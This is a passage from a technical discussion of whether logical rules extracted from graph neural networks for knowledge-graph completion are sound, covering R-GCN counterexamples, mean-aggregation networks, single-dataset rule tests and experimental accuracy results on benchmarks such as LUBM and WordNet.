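The network predicts S(a, b) at the node for the pair (a, b). In Tena Cucala and colleagues' encoding, this node has exactly one neighbour of each of colours 1 to 3 (a, b and the reversed pair) and none of colour 4. The theorem's proof attaches a new neighbour to the node, but no dataset can give a pair a second neighbour of the same colour.

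One can often repair the counterexample by going through a constant, which can have any number of neighbours:

1. Start with a body dataset from which the rule derives S(a, b), with a different constant for each variable.
2. Add d facts P(a, e_1), ..., P(a, e_d) with new constants. Each of them gives a new neighbour to a, namely the pair (a, e_j).
3. The first layer adds up the labels of these pairs at a, and the second layer passes the result on to the pair (a, b).
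4. If the number that multiplies d in the final sum is negative, a large enough d removes S(a, b) from the output.

For a two-layer network on WordNet, where entities have no unary labels, this works only if both colours in the sampled sequence are 1 or 2. Four of the 16 possible colour sequences meet this condition. Morris and colleagues count a channel as unbounded whichever colour sequence they found it with, so an unbounded channel does not by itself prove that every rule about the corresponding link is unsound. That conclusion is probably still right for most or all channels, because about 250 of the 1,000 samples should have suitable colours. To be certain, one would have to restrict the search to those four sequences.

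The repaired counterexample is an entity with very many facts. Real knowledge graphs contain such entities, but the labels are less realistic. If the sampling gives every label an even chance, each added pair has five or six of WordNet's 11 relations, and in step 2 each e_j would need all of those links to a. A search for more realistic counterexamples could give each pair only one relation. With four colour sequences and 11 relations, it would have only 44 combinations to try per network.

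### Has the network learned the rule?

Morris and colleagues conclude that an R-GCN may not have learned any sound rules even when its accuracy is very high. This follows from their results if "learned" means that the rule holds on every dataset. In the everyday sense, the R-GCN on WN-superhier seems to have learned a lot. It found 99.63% of the true test facts. Most of those facts were consequences of the injected rules, so it must have predicted nearly everything the rules derived on the test data.

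A search for unbounded channels also probably cannot distinguish a network that has learned a rule from one that has not. Suppose an untrained network has random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Each sampled combination then has about an even chance of making the last product negative, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly include such a combination for every channel. The search would therefore find that 100% of the channels are unbounded, as it did for the R-GCNs. The R-GCN result mainly shows that training did not remove the effect of negative weights. It doesn't show how many facts one would need to add before a prediction disappears.

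If ten additional facts about an entity are enough to make the network break the rule, it will often do so in use, but if it takes a million, the rule may hold on every graph anyone will ever build. The theorem guarantees that such a number exists for each rule, but finding it would require a search on the trained network.

### R-GCNs that divide by the number of neighbours

The networks in these experiments also lack the normalisation of the original R-GCN, because Morris and colleagues set its constants to 1. Their analysis requires constants that stay fixed after training, whereas the original constants depend on the graph. To classify entities, Schlichtkrull and colleagues divided the sum over neighbours by the number of neighbours under the relation in question. To predict links, they got the best validation results by dividing by the number of neighbours under all relations together.

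The difference affects the proof. If the network divides by the number of neighbours, d identical neighbours contribute an average instead of a sum. Their contribution approaches a limit as d grows, so adding more of them can no longer make the value arbitrarily low. A large enough negative weight can still make a rule unsound, but a small one no longer rules out every sound rule.

One also cannot add the division after training, because the weights were learned without it. The finding that every channel is unbounded therefore applies to R-GCNs with plain sums. Morris and Horrocks later showed that averaging also places severe limits on sound rules.

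Division may also reduce accuracy in practice. The original R-GCN did worse than some older methods on two datasets where the entities to be classified were connected only through hubs with many neighbours. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suspected that the fixed normalisation was partly responsible. A plain sum preserves the number of neighbours, which can be useful, but it also allows a hub to dominate everything else.

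### The case for requiring every dataset

Nobody knows in advance which graphs a network will receive, which is one reply to the objection that real graphs contain no such neighbourhoods. Morris and Horrocks note that the validation and test graphs of the standard benchmarks contain constants that are absent from the training data. Such benchmarks are meant to test whether a network works on a new graph, which may have larger hubs or other combinations of relations. Tena Cucala and colleagues likewise point out that there is no limit in advance on how many neighbours a node can have.

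Knowledge graphs also grow. An entity with 50 facts today may have 5,000 in a few years. If a channel is unbounded, enough new facts of the wrong kind will remove a prediction, even if those facts are irrelevant to it. In a graph that anyone can edit, someone could add such facts on purpose.

Another reply is that soundness guarantees a rule has no exceptions, which a high success rate on past data cannot do. Suppose a bank explains its credit decisions by a rule that held for 99.9% of past applicants. The next applicant who meets the rule's conditions may be an exception, and nobody can tell without running the network. The percentage may also differ in another bank's data.

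These replies justify the definition, but they don't show what the R-GCN has learned. Whether the smallest counterexample has ten facts or a million doesn't matter to a user who needs a proof of each prediction, unless the user can exclude large datasets. But a researcher who wants to know whether training has picked up a pattern learns more from the size of the counterexample than from the fact that one exists.

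### Weaker forms of soundness

Morris and colleagues named relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. Their follow-up papers, the 2025 paper on scoring functions by Morris and colleagues and the paper on mean networks by Morris and Horrocks, still require a rule to hold on every dataset. Several weaker requirements are possible, and related research already uses some of them.

One option is to limit the size of the dataset. Morris and Horrocks mention work by Schönherr and Lutz, who study which logical formulas networks with mean aggregation can express on graphs of any size, and separately on graphs with at most a fixed number of nodes. A rule could be called sound for datasets with at most n constants. For a knowledge graph with millions of entities, though, such a limit would still allow enormous neighbourhoods.

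Limiting the number of neighbours per constant would address the objection about hubs more directly. If adding 500 neighbours refutes a rule, the rule is unsound under any limit that allows them. It may still be sound under a limit of 100, unless a different combination of facts refutes it within that limit.

A limit could also come from what the relations mean. For example, a person has only one place of birth, so a counterexample in which someone has hundreds is irrelevant if the data never contains such errors. The rule would then have to hold on every dataset that satisfies a list of such constraints.

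Other approaches do not guarantee soundness. Ghosh's proportions measure how often an implication holds among all graphs of a given size. Morris and Horrocks also cite methods that extract logical explanations from graph neural networks and use data to test how closely the explanations match the network. One such method approximates the network with a decision tree and reads rules off the tree. The tree is not equivalent to the network, so the rules may be unsound even if they match the network well on the test data.

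If rules are sound only for a restricted class of datasets, the result for k rounds of applying them may not hold, because its proof relies on the rules being sound for the network's own output. Suppose a rule is sound only for datasets in which every constant has at most 100 neighbours. If the network's first run links one constant to 150 others, its output exceeds the limit. When the network then runs on that output, it may fail to predict what the rule derives. Keeping the result for k rounds would also require a proof that the network's output always stays within the limit.

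## Networks that average over neighbours

Dividing by the number of neighbours, as the original R-GCN does, can make a network withdraw a prediction even if none of its weights is negative. In a one-layer network adapted from an example by Morris and Horrocks, the value of U at a node v is

U(v) = (number of R-neighbours of v that have A) / (number of R-neighbours of v),

or 0 if v has no R-neighbours. The only non-zero weight is 1, the bias is 0 and the threshold is 0.5. The network therefore predicts U for every node at which at least half of the R-neighbours have A. The candidate rule is R(x, y) ∧ A(y) → U(x).

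| Dataset | Value of U at a | Network predicts U(a) |
|---|---|---|
| R(a, b), A(b) | 1 | yes |
| R(a, b), A(b), R(a, c) | 1/2 | yes |
| R(a, b), A(b), R(a, c), R(a, d) | 1/3 | no |

The rule derives U(a) on all three datasets, so the last one is a counterexample to the rule. The rule passes on both of its body datasets, which would be enough to prove soundness for a max or sum network with non-negative weights but is not enough for this network.

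An added fact can lower an average only if it gives a node another edge of a kind the node already has. A new label never lowers an average, and neither does a node's first edge of some kind, because the average over no neighbours counts as 0. Morris and Horrocks study mean networks with non-negative weights, where only averaging can cause a prediction to be withdrawn.

### A comparison that first-order logic cannot express

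Every max network has an equivalent program of rules with negation, but the network above has no equivalent program, even if rule bodies can use all of first-order logic, including "or", "not" and "for all". This is because a first-order formula can count neighbours only up to a fixed number, which depends on how deeply its quantifiers ("there is" and "for all") are nested.

A formula with quantifiers nested ten deep cannot distinguish a node that has ten neighbours with A and ten without from a node that has ten with A and eleven without. The formula can refer to at most ten further nodes at a time, and any choice of ten in one graph has a matching choice in the other. But the network computes an average of 10/20 for the first node and 10/21 for the second, so it predicts U only for the first. The same argument works for any depth, so it covers every finite program, because a finite program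 has a greatest depth.

A sum network can make the same comparison, but only with negative weights, since non-negative ones would make it monotonic.

Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, looked for a logic that matches what mean networks can express. Their *ratio modal logic* has conditions such as "at least a third of the neighbours have A". It matches mean networks exactly on graphs with at most some fixed number of nodes. Without a size limit, each can express properties that the other cannot. A mean network can detect that a node has more neighbours with P than with Q, which the logic cannot express. No mean network with continuous functions can express the logic's formula "for more than half of the neighbours, more than half of their own neighbours have P".

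Hauke and Wałęga (2026) report in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that mean networks still lack an exact description. They prove that sum networks can express strictly more than mean networks if each layer may combine its inputs by an arbitrary function. They conjecture that some mean networks have no sum equivalent when the layers are of the usual kind, with matrices and ReLU.

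### Diluting the neighbours

Since a complete program may not exist, Morris and Horrocks ask which rules can at least be sound. They consider a broad class of monotonic rules about single entities. A body in this class combines conditions by "and" and "or", and each condition requires either a label or at least n neighbours of some kind that meet a further condition of the same form. One such body is

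"x has D, at least three R-neighbours that have A or B, and an S-neighbour that itself has an R-neighbour with C".

If a rule with this body and head H(x) is sound for a non-negative mean network, so is D(x) ∧ R(x, y) ∧ S(x, z) → H(x). The number of R-neighbours, their labels and everything further away are irrelevant. In general, every sound rule in the class is covered by finitely many *simple* sound rules, whose bodies specify only the labels of x and the kinds of edge that leave it.

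The proof dilutes the neighbours until their labels no longer matter. Morris and Horrocks remove one condition at a time, but for a body without "or" the same idea works in one go:

1. Take a dataset in which the body is true at a constant a and the edges form a tree leading away from a.
2. For every kind of edge that leaves a, add m *blank* neighbours, which have no labels and no outgoing edges. The body is still true, so the network must predict H(a) for every m.
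3. As m grows, the blank neighbours dominate each average. The values at a approach those it would have if all its neighbours were blank. This step needs a continuous activation function, such as ReLU.
4. The value of H at a is at least the threshold for every m, so its limit is too. The network must therefore also predict H(a) when a has only blank neighbours, and one of each kind gives the same averages as a million.

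A body with "or" at the top level splits into several rules, each of which goes through the same steps.

In the network above, one neighbour with A and m blank ones give a the value 1/(1 + m), which tends to 0.

Step 4 also depends on the condition being "at least t" rather than "greater than t". If the network above predicted U for every value greater than 0, a single neighbour with A would be enough, however many other neighbours there were, because 1/(1 + m) is always positive. The rule R(x, y) ∧ A(y) → U(x) would then be sound, but R(x, y) → U(x) would not be. The two conditions give different results only if the limit exactly equals the threshold, which seems unlikely for trained weights but is easy to arrange by hand.

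### A test with one dataset

Checking a simple rule takes a single run. For the rule

A1(x) ∧ ... ∧ Ak(x) ∧ P1(x, y1) ∧ ... ∧ Pj(x, yj) → H(x)

the test dataset contains A1(a), ..., Ak(a) and P1(a, b), ..., Pj(a, b), where b is a different constant from a. The rule is sound exactly when the network predicts H(a) on this dataset. If the body is empty, the dataset is P(b, a), which gives a node to a but no neighbours.

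One dataset is enough because b is blank and, with non-negative weights, no node in any dataset has a lower value in any channel than a blank one. If the rule's body is true at some constant c in a large dataset, then c has at least the labels of a and at least one neighbour of each required kind. An average is never below its lowest member, so c's average over each required kind of neighbour is at least the value of b. Edges of other kinds can only add to the result. At every layer, c's values are therefore at least as high as those of a.

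In a one-layer network, a blank node contributes 0 to the average over its neighbour's neighbours. With two layers, a bias in the first layer can give every node, including blank ones, the value 1 in some channel. The average of that channel over a node's neighbours is then 1 if the node has any neighbours and 0 if it has none, so the rule R(x, y) → U(x) can be sound.

For the network that compares neighbours, the simple body with the most conditions is A(x) ∧ U(x) ∧ R(x, y). On the test dataset A(a), U(a), R(a, b), the network gives U the value 0 at a, so the rule with this body and head U is unsound. Every other simple rule for U has fewer conditions and is also unsound. By the theorem, no rule in the whole class with head U is sound for this network.

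There are finitely many simple rules, even though they cover an infinite class, but each additional predicate doubles the number of possible bodies. For a WordNet dataset with 11 relations, the pair encoding adds four colours, which makes 15 predicates and 2¹⁵ possible bodies. With 11 possible heads, that gives 360,448 rules, and Morris and Horrocks could test all of them. On benchmarks with more relations, they tested only short rules.

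### A sound rule for a single prediction

A network with no sound monotonic rules still makes predictions, and each of them has a sound rule that derives it. The rule has to be able to say "at most", which makes it non-monotonic. For a network with L layers and a predicted fact U(a), Morris and Horrocks build its body as follows:

1. List the labels of a.
2. For each kind of edge that leaves a, require as many different neighbours as a has, and describe each of them in the same way, with one layer fewer. At depth L, list only labels.
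3. For each of these kinds, add that there are no more neighbours than those listed.

On the dataset R(a, b), A(b), the one-layer network predicts U(a). The construction gives the rule

"x has an R-neighbour with A, and at most one R-neighbour" → U(x).

In first-order notation, the rule's body is R(x, y) ∧ A(y) ∧ ∀z (R(x, z) → z = y), where ∀z means "for all z". The dataset with two extra neighbours is no longer a counterexample, because the body is false there.

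To see why such rules are always sound, suppose the body is true at c in some other dataset. For each kind of edge that the rule mentions, the neighbours of c then pair off exactly with those of a. Each neighbour of c has at least the labels of its partner, so each average covers the same number of nodes, with values at least as high. The rule need not mention missing labels or missing kinds of edge, since adding them cannot lower any of the network's values.

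The upper limits are often stricter than necessary. One can raise a limit if the network still makes the prediction after the corresponding number of blank neighbours has joined the dataset. In the example, one blank neighbour lowers the value to 1/2, which still reaches the threshold, and a second lowers it to 1/3. The limit can therefore be two but not three:

"x has an R-neighbour with A, and at most two R-neighbours" → U(x).

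One can also shorten the rule by deleting labels from the dataset and rebuilding the rule, as long as the network still makes the prediction. Edges are harder to delete. If a has four R-neighbours and one removes a single R-edge, the new rule allows at most three R-neighbours and no longer applies to a in the original dataset. All the edges of one kind at a node have to be deleted together, because the rule then sets no limit for that kind.

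These changes can lead to different rules for the same prediction. Suppose a has four R-neighbours, three of them labelled A. Deleting one label gives the rule "at least two with A, and at most four in all". Keeping all three and raising the limit gives "at least three with A, and at most six in all". For every k ≥ 1, the rule "at least k with A, and at most 2k in all" is sound for this network. Together these rules derive everything the network predicts for U, but there are infinitely many of them.

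### Accuracy and sound rules in trained networks

Morris and Horrocks trained two-layer mean networks on seven datasets with five random seeds each. They trained one version with unrestricted weights and one with non-negative weights. LUBM, a benchmark of artificial data about universities, tests entity classification, and the other datasets test link prediction with the pair encoding. The rule counts are averages per network and exclude subsumed rules and rules with empty bodies.

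| Dataset | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, non-negative | Sound simple rules | Longest bodies tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 | 4 conditions |
| WN-hier | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 | all |
| WN-sym | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 | all |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 | all |
| Freebase v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 | 1 condition |
| WordNet v1 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 | all |
| NELL v1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 | 2 conditions |

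Non-negative weights lowered accuracy on LUBM and lowered it much more on the dataset with non-monotonic injected rules. Accuracy rose on the other five datasets. The largest gain, on NELL v1, came entirely from recall, which rose from 53.4% to 99.4% while precision fell from 93.8% to 88.8%. An unsuitable threshold may explain part of the difference, as with the R-GCNs on this benchmark.

The number of sound rules follows accuracy even less closely than it did for sum networks. The dataset on which the non-negative networks were least accurate has the second-highest number of sound rules. On WN-sym, where the networks made no mistakes on the test data, five networks had only two sound rules between them.

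Morris and Horrocks find the WN-sym result especially concerning, because all the injected symmetry rules, R(x, y) → R(y, x), were sound for the non-negative sum networks in the 2024 experiments. They explain that the theorem excludes such rules. Under the pair encoding, a simple rule can only contain links between the same two entities in the same order, as in R(x, y) ∧ S(x, y) → T(x, y).

But dilution, like the proof about unbounded channels, can add neighbours that no dataset produces under the pair encoding. The pair (b, a) always has exactly one reversed partner, (a, b), so adding facts cannot dilute that partner's contribution. A mean network that copies the R value of the reversed partner predicts R(b, a) on every dataset that contains R(a, b), so the symmetry rule is sound for the whole pipeline from dataset to predictions, although the search for simple rules would miss it. The count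 of 0.4 therefore does not show that the injected rules are unsound for the trained models. A test of the whole pipeline would have to dilute the neighbours of constants but not the single reversed partner of each pair.

### Everything is a publication

On LUBM, the non-negative networks had an average of two sound rules with an empty body. The ones Morris and Horrocks report include a rule that makes every entity a publication and another that makes every entity an undergraduate student. On Freebase v1 there were 29 per network, including one that makes any two entities siblings if they occur together in a fact.

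The publication rule arises because publications in LUBM have no incoming edges, and in these experiments information travelled along the edges. A publication whose label is missing from the input therefore gets the same score as a blank node. In a non-negative network, no node can score lower than a blank one, so if the network recognises this publication, it must also classify every other node as a publication. Otherwise, it misses all publications of this kind. A network with negative weights can avoid both errors by treating incoming edges as evidence against the label.

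This probably explains some of the lost accuracy on LUBM. When the weights were restricted to be non-negative, recall hardly changed (97.2% to 96.4%), but precision fell from 96.9% to 87.8%, as expected of networks that predict too much. Max and sum networks lost about as much accuracy under the same restriction, so the loss is not due to averaging.

Other rules are less absurd but just as informative. The sound rules for some networks include the sensible rule that research assistants are graduate students, and for some they include the incorrect rule that graduate students are research assistants. In samples from the five networks, different rules classify anyone who advises a student as a full professor, an associate professor or an assistant professor. Having an advisee is weak evidence of a professor's rank, so a user who sees these rules knows not to rely on the networks to predict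 rank.

Neither an accuracy of 91.5% nor a correct prediction shows any of this. One of the networks correctly classified an entity as a publication, but the rule that explains this prediction is the one with the empty body, so the network would have given the same answer for a professor or a department. Finding such rules takes little compute, because a single run on a node with no labels and no neighbours shows every class that the network assigns to everything.

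The diagnosis applies only to the non-negative networks, and the fault it finds may come from the non-negativity restriction, as the publication rule does. A network with no absurd sound rules may have no sensible ones either. On WordNet v1, the search found no sound rules for networks with 95.5% accuracy.

### What a long rule explains

Morris and Horrocks also built rules for the correct predictions on the LUBM test set, 1,990 per network on average. The rules that describe the whole neighbourhood had 25 conditions on average. In an improved procedure, they first tested a rule made from the entity's labels, then one that also includes the types of edge it has, and described the whole neighbourhood only if both rules were unsound. This reduced the average number of conditions to 11.

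The average of 11 conditions per rule is misleading, because a simple rule was enough for all but 22 of the 1,990 predictions, and the published examples of simple rules have at most two conditions. If each simple rule had two, they would account for about 4,000 of the roughly 22,000 conditions, and the other 22 rules would average about 800. One rule, which explains why an entity is a department, has 1,914. A typical explanation on LUBM is therefore very short, but about one in a hundred is too long to read easily.

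Even a readable neighbourhood rule may explain little. Under one such rule from the published sample, an entity is a university if it granted exactly one undergraduate degree, to a graduate student who wrote exactly one publication. A simple rule for another university requires only that the entity granted an undergraduate degree to someone. If the simple rule is sound for the same network, the prediction did not depend on the student's publication record.

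The difficulty is that the construction uses the network only to confirm the prediction and to determine how many layers to describe. Any two non-negative mean networks with two layers that make the same prediction therefore get the same rule, even if one has learned a sensible pattern and the other classifies every entity as a university. Before any shortening, such a rule restates the input and guarantees that the network will give the same answer for any entity with the same arrangement of neighbours, but it does not show which of the 25 conditions mattered.

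Deleting labels and raising limits does use the network's weights, because each step involves checking whether the prediction still holds. Any condition that cannot be deleted from the final rule is necessary for the prediction, given the other conditions. Morris and Horrocks describe this procedure but used only the search for simple rules in their experiments, so it is unclear how short the remaining rules would become.

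Short rules are easy to get without a guarantee of soundness, but Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *LogicXGNN* that existing rule-based explanations of graph neural networks may appear faithful yet be unreliable in practice. Morris and Horrocks suggest that max or sum networks may be the better choice where provable soundness matters.
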